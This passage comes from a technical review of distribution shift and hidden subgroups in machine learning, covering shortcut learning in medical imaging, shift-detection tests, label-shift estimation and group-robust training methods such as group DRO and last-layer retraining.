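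Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

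### Tissue slides from many centres

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same weakness in pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on microscope images of tissue so that other developers can reuse their features. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and the differences are visible in the images.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

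robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. An index below 1 means the features group images more by centre than by cancer type. Only one model scored above 1, at 1.2.

The researchers then used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For two cancers with slides from all five centres, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when the classifier was wrong. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For the worst model, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. Each available combination of centre and cancer type had the same number of slides, so the errors did not depend on one centre being rare.

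In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the data covered about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, and the models' features predicted which centre a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

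Corrections that leave the foundation model unchanged, such as standardising stain colours, reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used further training to raise the average robustness index of every model it tested, with scores converging towards about 0.9 on the 20-model benchmark's scale, which has a maximum of 1. A higher index means that the features depend less on the centre, but diagnostic errors may remain.

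Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, tested whether a link between centre and diagnosis causes errors. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer. In one run, with no training images from a centre called Asterand, the network misclassified 48 of 256 Asterand images of the first type and 149 of 257 of the second. When the researchers added Asterand images of only the second type to the training data, errors on that type fell to 2, but errors on the first type rose to 198. The network had apparently learned to treat signs of the centre as signs of the second type of cancer.

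The average error on the withheld cancer type rose in all 30 comparisons, by between 7 and 57 percentage points. The comparisons covered three network designs and five combinations of centres, with each cancer type withheld in turn. Part of the increase may have arisen simply because adding images of only one type makes that type more common in the training data, which could bias the network towards it at every centre. The test images came only from the centre in question, so the results don't show whether error also rose at other centres. The experiment created the link on purpose, but the same pattern could arise by accident if a hospital contributed only one kind of case to a shared dataset.

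### Tables of records

An expert may be able to see the drain or the marker in an image, but a table of records may contain no trace of the missing variable that a person could recognise. Reddy and colleagues therefore looked for statistical signs of hidden confounding in eight real datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps. Boosted decision trees, the most accurate of the five methods they tried, averaged 85.2% accuracy in familiar environments and 77.0% in new ones.

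Their measure is mutual information, which is zero if two variables are independent and grows with how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They estimated it between the environment E, such as the state a household lives in, and the inputs X, between E and the outcome Y, and between E and each of X and Y given the other. In a pure covariate shift, I(Y;E|X) is zero because knowing the environment doesn't help predict the outcome once the inputs are known. In a pure label shift, I(X;E|Y) is zero. All the estimates were above zero in all eight datasets, and Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden confounding shift.

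One column of their results cannot be correct. The outcomes are yes-or-no variables, so nothing can reveal more than one bit about them, yet seven of the eight estimates of I(Y;E|X) are close to 2. The estimates also violate an identity that holds for any data:

I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y)

For readmission, the left side is 2.129 and the right side is 0.175. The last column of the table shows the value of I(Y;E|X) that the identity gives if the other three estimates are accurate.

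| Dataset | Inputs, I(X;E) | Outcome, I(Y;E) | Inputs once outcome is known | Outcome once inputs are known, reported | Same, from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 0.222 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.019 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
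| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.183 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (education) | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The corrected values are much smaller but still positive, so the data may well contain more than a pure covariate or label shift. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because those tests compare estimates from random subsets of the same data and cannot detect an error that all the estimates share.

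Even perfect estimates would not show that a hidden variable influences both inputs and outcome. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so who receives them at a given income varies by state. If incomes also differ between states for unrelated reasons, every measure is above zero without any common hidden cause. Reddy and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible hidden variables, including state economic policies that affect both household income and the use of food stamps. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the drop in accuracy to such policies as the radiologist traced missed diagnoses to chest drains. The measure also requires data that records which environment each example came from, and it does not show whether the affected groups are rare or harder to predict.

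### Style in reward models

Text can also carry traces of its source, which is a concern for both classifiers of malicious prompts and reward models. Reward models score language models' answers in place of human judges during training. Developers usually fit them to pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the answers marked as better tend to share a style, a reward model can learn to reward the style itself.

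*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one stylistic feature of an answer at a time and compared models' preferences with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the tests. In the training data for widely used reward models, preferred and rejected answers appeared to differ in style, so the likely cause is how the pairs were put together rather than the rarity of a style. Some of the disagreement may not come from style, since a model can also differ from the majority when two answers are about equally good.

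Answers written by the same language model may also form a hidden group. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under others, and found that this relative likelihood correlated with the scores of several reward models, including some of the best. The paper suggests that reward models may have learned the styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are common in public preference data. The correlation alone does not prove this, because answers typical of a particular model could also be better.

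## How can a shift be detected, and can it be traced to hidden groups?

Researchers discovered the role of chest drains and scanners by looking at images, after the models had already learned to rely on such clues. A developer with a model in use would prefer an automatic warning when new cases stop resembling the old ones. Statistical tests can give that warning, often without new labels. It is harder to establish whether the change does harm and whether a hidden group caused it.

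### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the old and new cases come from the same distribution. The analyst computes a number that measures how different the two samples are. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. That limit is also the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. A test's power, its probability of detecting a real change, grows with the size of the samples.

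For a single input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which researchers also use to choose data splits, compares all the inputs together. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that is near 1 for similar cases and near 0 for very different ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use κ(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between cases. With m old cases x and n new cases x′, the estimate is

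MMD² = 1/(m² − m) Σ_{i≠j} κ(xᵢ,xⱼ) + 1/(n² − n) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′ᵢ,x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ_{i,j} κ(xᵢ,x′ⱼ)

This is the average similarity among old cases, plus the average similarity among new cases, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If the distributions are the same, the terms roughly cancel. MMD is also the distance between the two samples' average positions in the kernel's feature space, where κ is the dot product.

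The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the old and new cases, splits them at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. Suppose the old readings are 0 and 1, the new ones are 2 and 3, and σ is 1. MMD² is then about 0.5. There are only two other ways to divide the four readings into pairs, and both give a negative value. Only the real division, one of three, gives a value as high as 0.5, so the p-value is 0.33. Four readings can never give a p-value below 0.05, however far apart they are.

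A classifier two-sample test checks for a shift by training a classifier to tell old cases from new. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 100 old and 100 new cases held out, guessing would get 113 or more of the 200 right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of a shift.

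### How the tests compare

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They changed the set of new images, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class, and counted how often each test detected the change.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an existing classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
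| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method applied a KS test to each class probability from a classifier that already did the main task. When only 10% of images were affected, it detected the shift 66% of the time, even with 10,000 new images. Of the simulated changes, removing images of one class is the most like a new mix of groups. The method detected this change in 7% of trials with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

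Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran three of the KS and MMD tests and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average. But the original ranking has held up less well on medical images. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, simulated a switch from a mixed population to a single subgroup. No individual image was unusual, so a search for outliers would not have helped. The classifier two-sample test did best throughout. In eye scans, it detected a change to lower-quality images in 99% of trials with 100 new images, against 22% for MMD at the same resolution. A change to female patients only was harder to detect, and the classifier test found it in 78% of trials at full resolution and 8% at a lower one.

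The two studies counted images differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the available sample, so a small sample left it little to learn from. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of separate images and counted only those used in the final test. A hospital that has just started using a model has no such collection of new images. When the classifier was trained on only 1% of the training images, the power to detect a shift from 100 test images fell to 72%. The simulated shifts were also large. In one of the milder ones, the researchers sampled low-quality images five times as often, which raised their share from about 40% to 77%.

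The best test also depends on what changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that tests on a diagnostic model's outputs were best at detecting a change in disease rate. But those tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women in chest X-rays. MMD detected 85% of those changes with 250 images when it used features from networks trained without labels.

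They combined the two kinds of test to identify the type of shift. Their method estimates the new disease rate, resamples the old images to match it, and tests again. If the difference in image features disappears, the method attributes the shift to the disease rate. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure changes in disease rate and 85% of mixed changes. It cannot distinguish a new mix of patients from a new scanner, so it does not trace a shift to a hidden group.

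### Estimating the new class proportions

If only the frequency of each class has changed, a classifier's predictions on unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. In their example, a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease suddenly flags 5% of patients in January, and the clinic wants to know the true rate.

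The well-water version of the kidney clinic shows how the calculation works. The classifier there is simple: it labels a patient as ill if their blood pressure is high. In the first clinic's labelled records, it flags 70% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The second clinic has no diagnoses yet, but the classifier flags 32.5% of its patients. If q is the share who are ill, then

0.325 = 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q)

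which gives q = 0.125/0.5 = 25%, the correct prevalence. The clinic can now correct its risk estimates. Among patients with high blood pressure, the risk is 0.7 × 0.25/0.325, or 54%, up from 28% at the first clinic.

For any number of classes, the method solves Cw = μ. C is the confusion matrix, which gives the frequency of each combination of predicted and true class in the old data. μ lists how often the classifier predicts each class in the new data, and w is the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. In the example,

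| | Truly ill | Truly healthy | Predicted at second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ill | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.325 |
| Predicted healthy | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.675 |

The solution is w = (2.5, 0.83), so illness is 2.5 times as common as before. These ratios can also serve as weights for retraining the classifier on the old data.

The method assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, that every class in the new data occurs in the old data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible when the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, but a poor one makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the last step divides by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which doubles any sampling error in the share of patients flagged.

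Hidden groups can break the assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same. In the diabetes version of the example, the classifier flags 57% of the ill and 24% of the healthy at the first clinic, and 52% of all patients at the second. The same calculation gives a prevalence of 84% at the second clinic, but the true figure is 27%. Nothing in the unlabelled data reveals the mistake, because the equation has a valid solution.

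### Why small groups are hard to monitor

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a group's share of its patients has risen from 5% to 10%. If it records membership, it can compare the two shares directly. For 80% power at a 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each sample is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With shares p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, this comes to about 430.

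If membership is hidden, the clinic has to guess it from a proxy. Suppose the proxy identifies 70% of members and wrongly includes 10% of everyone else. When the true share rises from 5% to 10%, the apparent share rises from 0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13% to 16%. The difference to detect is then three points instead of five, and most of the patients in the apparent group don't belong to it. The formula gives about 2,150 patients per sample, five times as many as when membership is known.

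The clinic could recover the true shares using the algebra of black-box shift estimation, but only if it knows both error rates and they have not changed. To measure them, it needs some patients whose group membership is known. The task is harder still with a general test such as MMD, because the group to look for is not specified.

Monitoring accuracy within a small group takes even more data. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% requires about 200 group members per sample. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the clinic must collect about 3,900 diagnoses per sample to include that many.

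### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Some shifts don't change the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Suppose 30% of patients in both the north and the south have high blood pressure, but the risk of kidney disease among those patients is 10% in the north and 40% in the south. If the southern share of patients rises from 20% to 80%, the overall risk among patients with high blood pressure rises from 16% to 34%, but P(X) stays the same. The model's outputs depend only on X, so their distribution doesn't change either, and no test on unlabelled data can detect the shift, however large the sample.

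Pullu and colleagues ran tests for shift on 20 artificial data streams in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. In four of the five families of streams, tests on single inputs detected none of the changes. In the fifth, they detected changes only because of a flaw in how the data was generated. MMD and other tests that compared inputs and true labels together detected the change in every stream.

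The researchers then added artificial labels to a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop and changed some of the labels partway through. When the change affected 5–10% of labels, a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. The test was unreliable when the change affected less than 0.6% of labels. The change also made positive labels more common, so the test may have worked partly by detecting the shift in P(Y).

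True labels often arrive late or not at all. Using the model's own predictions in their place does not help detect a shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, because the joint distribution of inputs and predictions is then also unchanged.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, largely because the sixes were drawn at slightly different angles. The difference did not affect accuracy in any worrying way. With enough data, an ordinary two-sample test will flag even a trivial difference. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) points out that image models often work well on data that differs from their training set, so it tests whether two distributions are close enough rather than identical.

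For a subpopulation shift, the change in average loss is

Σ_z (new share of z − old share of z) × (average loss in z)

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses this relation to show that the harm depends on the size and direction of the shift and on the differences between groups. At the two clinics, the southern share rose by 60 percentage points and accuracy was 38 points lower for southerners, so average accuracy fell by 22.8 points. The opposite shift would have raised it by the same amount. Koch and colleagues' eye-scan model was 86.8% accurate overall, 87.9% accurate for women and 84.3% accurate for patients with other conditions such as cataracts. An alarm triggered by a shift to an all-female population would therefore have coincided with a slight rise in accuracy.

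To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the main model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the whole sample. The selected cases are the most unusual ones, though, so a model could fail on them and still do well on most new data.

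*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies foundation models for tabular data. Its method uses no labels and raises an alarm only when one signal indicates a shift and another, based on the model's confidence, indicates harm. The second condition can only remove alarms, so it cannot increase the false alarm rate. But a low harm signal can mean either that the shift is harmless or that the model's confidence is badly wrong.

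Hidden groups can cause that kind of miscalibration. In the diabetes example, if the second clinic keeps using the first clinic's risk estimates, the average squared error rises from 0.094 to 0.198. Estimating the error on the assumption that those risks are still correct would give only 0.122.

### Tracing a drop in performance

With some labels from the new setting, an analyst can ask how much of a performance drop comes from different inputs and how much from a different relation between inputs and outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make this comparison on a shared distribution s, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

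s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the old and new settings, and let E_p, E_q and E_s be averages over the three input distributions. The total change in loss then splits into

E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

The middle term measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X), and the outer terms measure the effects of changed inputs. The left term is large if difficult but familiar cases have become more common, and the right term is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones provides the weights needed to estimate the averages over s.

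In the diabetes example, the increase of 0.104 in squared error splits into 0.012, 0.075 and 0.016. The second part, nearly three quarters of the increase, comes from a change in the overall relation between blood pressure and disease, even though that relation is the same as before within each district. The calculation identifies the right kind of problem but does not show that the districts are responsible.

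Cai and colleagues show the same limit with census data. They trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who did not know that education was missing would have had to guess it from knowledge of the subject.

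An average can also hide a large drop in performance in one part of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has had a drop above a chosen limit. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it. In simulations where the relation between inputs and outcome changed only in one subgroup, SHIFT detected the problem 56% of the time, compared with 6% for MMD.

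The researchers also applied SHIFT to a model that predicted hospital readmissions. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly disadvantaged patients, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records in different ways. Once they corrected it, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. SHIFT defines subgroups by the recorded inputs, so it can find a hidden group only if those inputs reveal who belongs to it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a similar search in medicine and suggests choosing which cases to label so that the test has more power when labels are scarce.

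A causal graph allows a more detailed diagnosis. Schrouff and colleagues tested whether each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differed between the old and new settings. They weighted the cases so that those causes had the same distribution in both. In their skin cases, a model's largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05% in the United States to 12.86% in Colombia. After the weighting, the images and the frequencies of three conditions still differed, so the difference in patients' ages did not fully explain the shift.

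An unobserved variable that affects ages, diagnoses and images could produce this pattern, but so could several unrelated changes. The graph omitted variables that were missing from either dataset, so the tests could not distinguish between these explanations. The results also depend on the graph being correct.

Other methods describe a shift by showing how to turn the old data into the new. One sorts the old cases into clusters and moves each cluster by a fixed amount to bring the two datasets closer. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, applied it to census records of people with low and high incomes. It reduced the distance between the two datasets by 87%, but partly by turning a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. Among women, the reduction was only 73.6%. Optimising for the worst-off group instead raised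 the reduction among women to 81.8% and barely changed the overall figure. The explanation then relied on changes in education and age rather than sex. This correction requires recorded groups in both datasets, so researchers cannot apply it directly to a group that nobody has identified.

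## What can training achieve when the groups are known?

When every training example has a group label, a developer can train a model to perform well in each group instead of on average. Researchers judge methods that work without group labels against the results of this training.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group that does worst. If L_g(f) is the average loss of predictor f in group g, the goal is

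min_f max_g L_g(f) = min_f max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(f)

where the weights q_g are not negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal, since the worst mixture of groups is the worst group alone, but the right-hand side is easier to work with because the weights can change gradually. The finished predictor does not take the group as an input, so the labels are needed only during training.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed the usual algorithm in their 2019 paper. In a version that uses examples from every group at each step, it works as follows:

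1. Compute the current loss ℓ_g of each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(ηℓ_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model by gradient descent on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g ℓ_g.

Suppose the step size is 1 and three groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The multipliers are 1.22, 1.65 and 4.48, so the new weights are 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. If the losses stayed the same for another step, the third group's weight would rise to 0.83. Step sizes in practice are much smaller. With η = 0.01, the third group's weight would rise only from 0.333 to 0.336 in one step.

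An older algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that, for convex losses, the error of their version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. The extra computation takes less than 5% of the running time.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularisation

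The first results were disappointing. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training (ERM) and group DRO under three training regimes.

| Regime | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
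| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the first row, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so group DRO had no worst group left to work on.

When a network cannot fit all its training examples, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% under ordinary training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

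Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

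A simpler method is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. After tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%.

Fixed group weights can fail even if the developer chooses them perfectly. Suppose there are two groups and three available models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO picks the third because its worst-group loss is the lowest. No fixed weighting picks it, because its weighted average loss is always 0.6 and one of the other two always has 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for non-convex losses. For convex losses, suitable weights exist, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

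### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of this complexity was necessary. They compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, and reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. They also tried balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and grouped by the identities they mention.

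The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. They chose the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The last column shows the average when they chose by overall accuracy instead.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
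| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

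Group DRO's lead over balanced groups comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampled groups average 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling used 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Averaged over the datasets, it took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also depended much less on regularisation. With weak regularisation, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighted groups.

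In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, which occurs in only about 7% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that a network therefore has to learn other features, and that balancing removes this minor problem but discards most of the training data.

The group labels mattered most for choosing a model. Group DRO with labels in training but not in validation averaged 65.6%, worse than ordinary training with labels in validation only (73.5%). Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA in the 2019 results and 79.7% here, probably because this search covered more settings, including learning rate and batch size. Older comparisons are therefore hard to interpret, since any claimed improvement over ordinary training depends heavily on how well the baseline was tuned.

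Later work found that balancing the classes alone is less dependable. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that drawing small classes more often, or giving them more weight, can make worst-group accuracy collapse under standard settings. Discarding data to equalise the classes can also lower it on some datasets. This is consistent with the poor results for subsampled classes in the table, which Idrissi and colleagues suggest may occur because a rare group inside a large class loses most of its few examples.

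Discarding majority examples does more than reduce how much a large network has to memorise. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it can also lower the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers if the data have heavy tails. These classifiers place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so its position depends on extreme examples. A large group tends to have more extreme examples than a small group, and making the groups equal in size removes that asymmetry.

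### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balance the groups only in the final step. They train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group is the same size. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. They also add a penalty that reduces the new layer's use of unnecessary features.

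| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, yet it roughly matches group DRO, which needs them for all the training data. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on the two image datasets, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI.

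Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how well networks learn the necessary features through ordinary training. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the first network could recognise the birds almost as well. It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably helped, but networks trained from scratch gave similar results on simpler images.

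Retraining only the last layer has limits. In one artificial task, the top half of each image showed an easy digit that always matched the label, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The researchers could not recover the harder feature, the vehicle, well from the network. They also tested networks on images whose shape and texture point to different objects. A standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without normal textures raised this to 34.0%, but a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They got higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

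In 2023 other researchers reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data had the same imbalance as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested this claim by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for the training and held-out sets. Retraining brought significant gains only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm if the balance was worse. The earlier gains seem to have come from class balancing and from held-out data that happened to contain more minority examples. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best choice.

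### Which groups should a developer use?

All these methods take the list of groups as given. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues changed the list while keeping the data and methods the same. They modelled their experiment on the chest X-ray case in which drains and wires explained a performance gap between men and women. Each example has a label Y, a spurious attribute A and a second attribute S.

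| Dataset | Label Y | Spurious attribute A | Second attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion |

In the training data, A matched the label Y in 95% of examples with one value of S and 80% of those with the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of Y, A and S were equally common. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on A, and its AUC was 0.10 to 0.25 lower on the test data than on data with the same mix as the training data. Accuracy also differed between the two S groups, so a developer who checked for disparities might well have chosen to correct for S.

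The researchers tried four methods. Two, group DRO and resampling, change how much each group counts. The third gives each group its own output layer, and the fourth aligns the features of different groups. They defined the groups in 15 ways for the first two methods and 12 ways for the others. These included finer splits, random groups and groups with wrong labels. They trained 306 models in total.

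Defining groups by A and Y together raised the AUC by more than 0.10 in some cases, but defining them by S lowered it in 10 of 16 experiments. Averaged over the four datasets, group DRO and resampling with S-based groups did not help even the S groups themselves.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-off S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
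| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| A and Y | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Y, S and A | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how close each grouping can bring the training data to the balanced test data. If p_j is the share of combination j after reweighting, the distance is

D = Σ_j (1/8) ln((1/8)/p_j)

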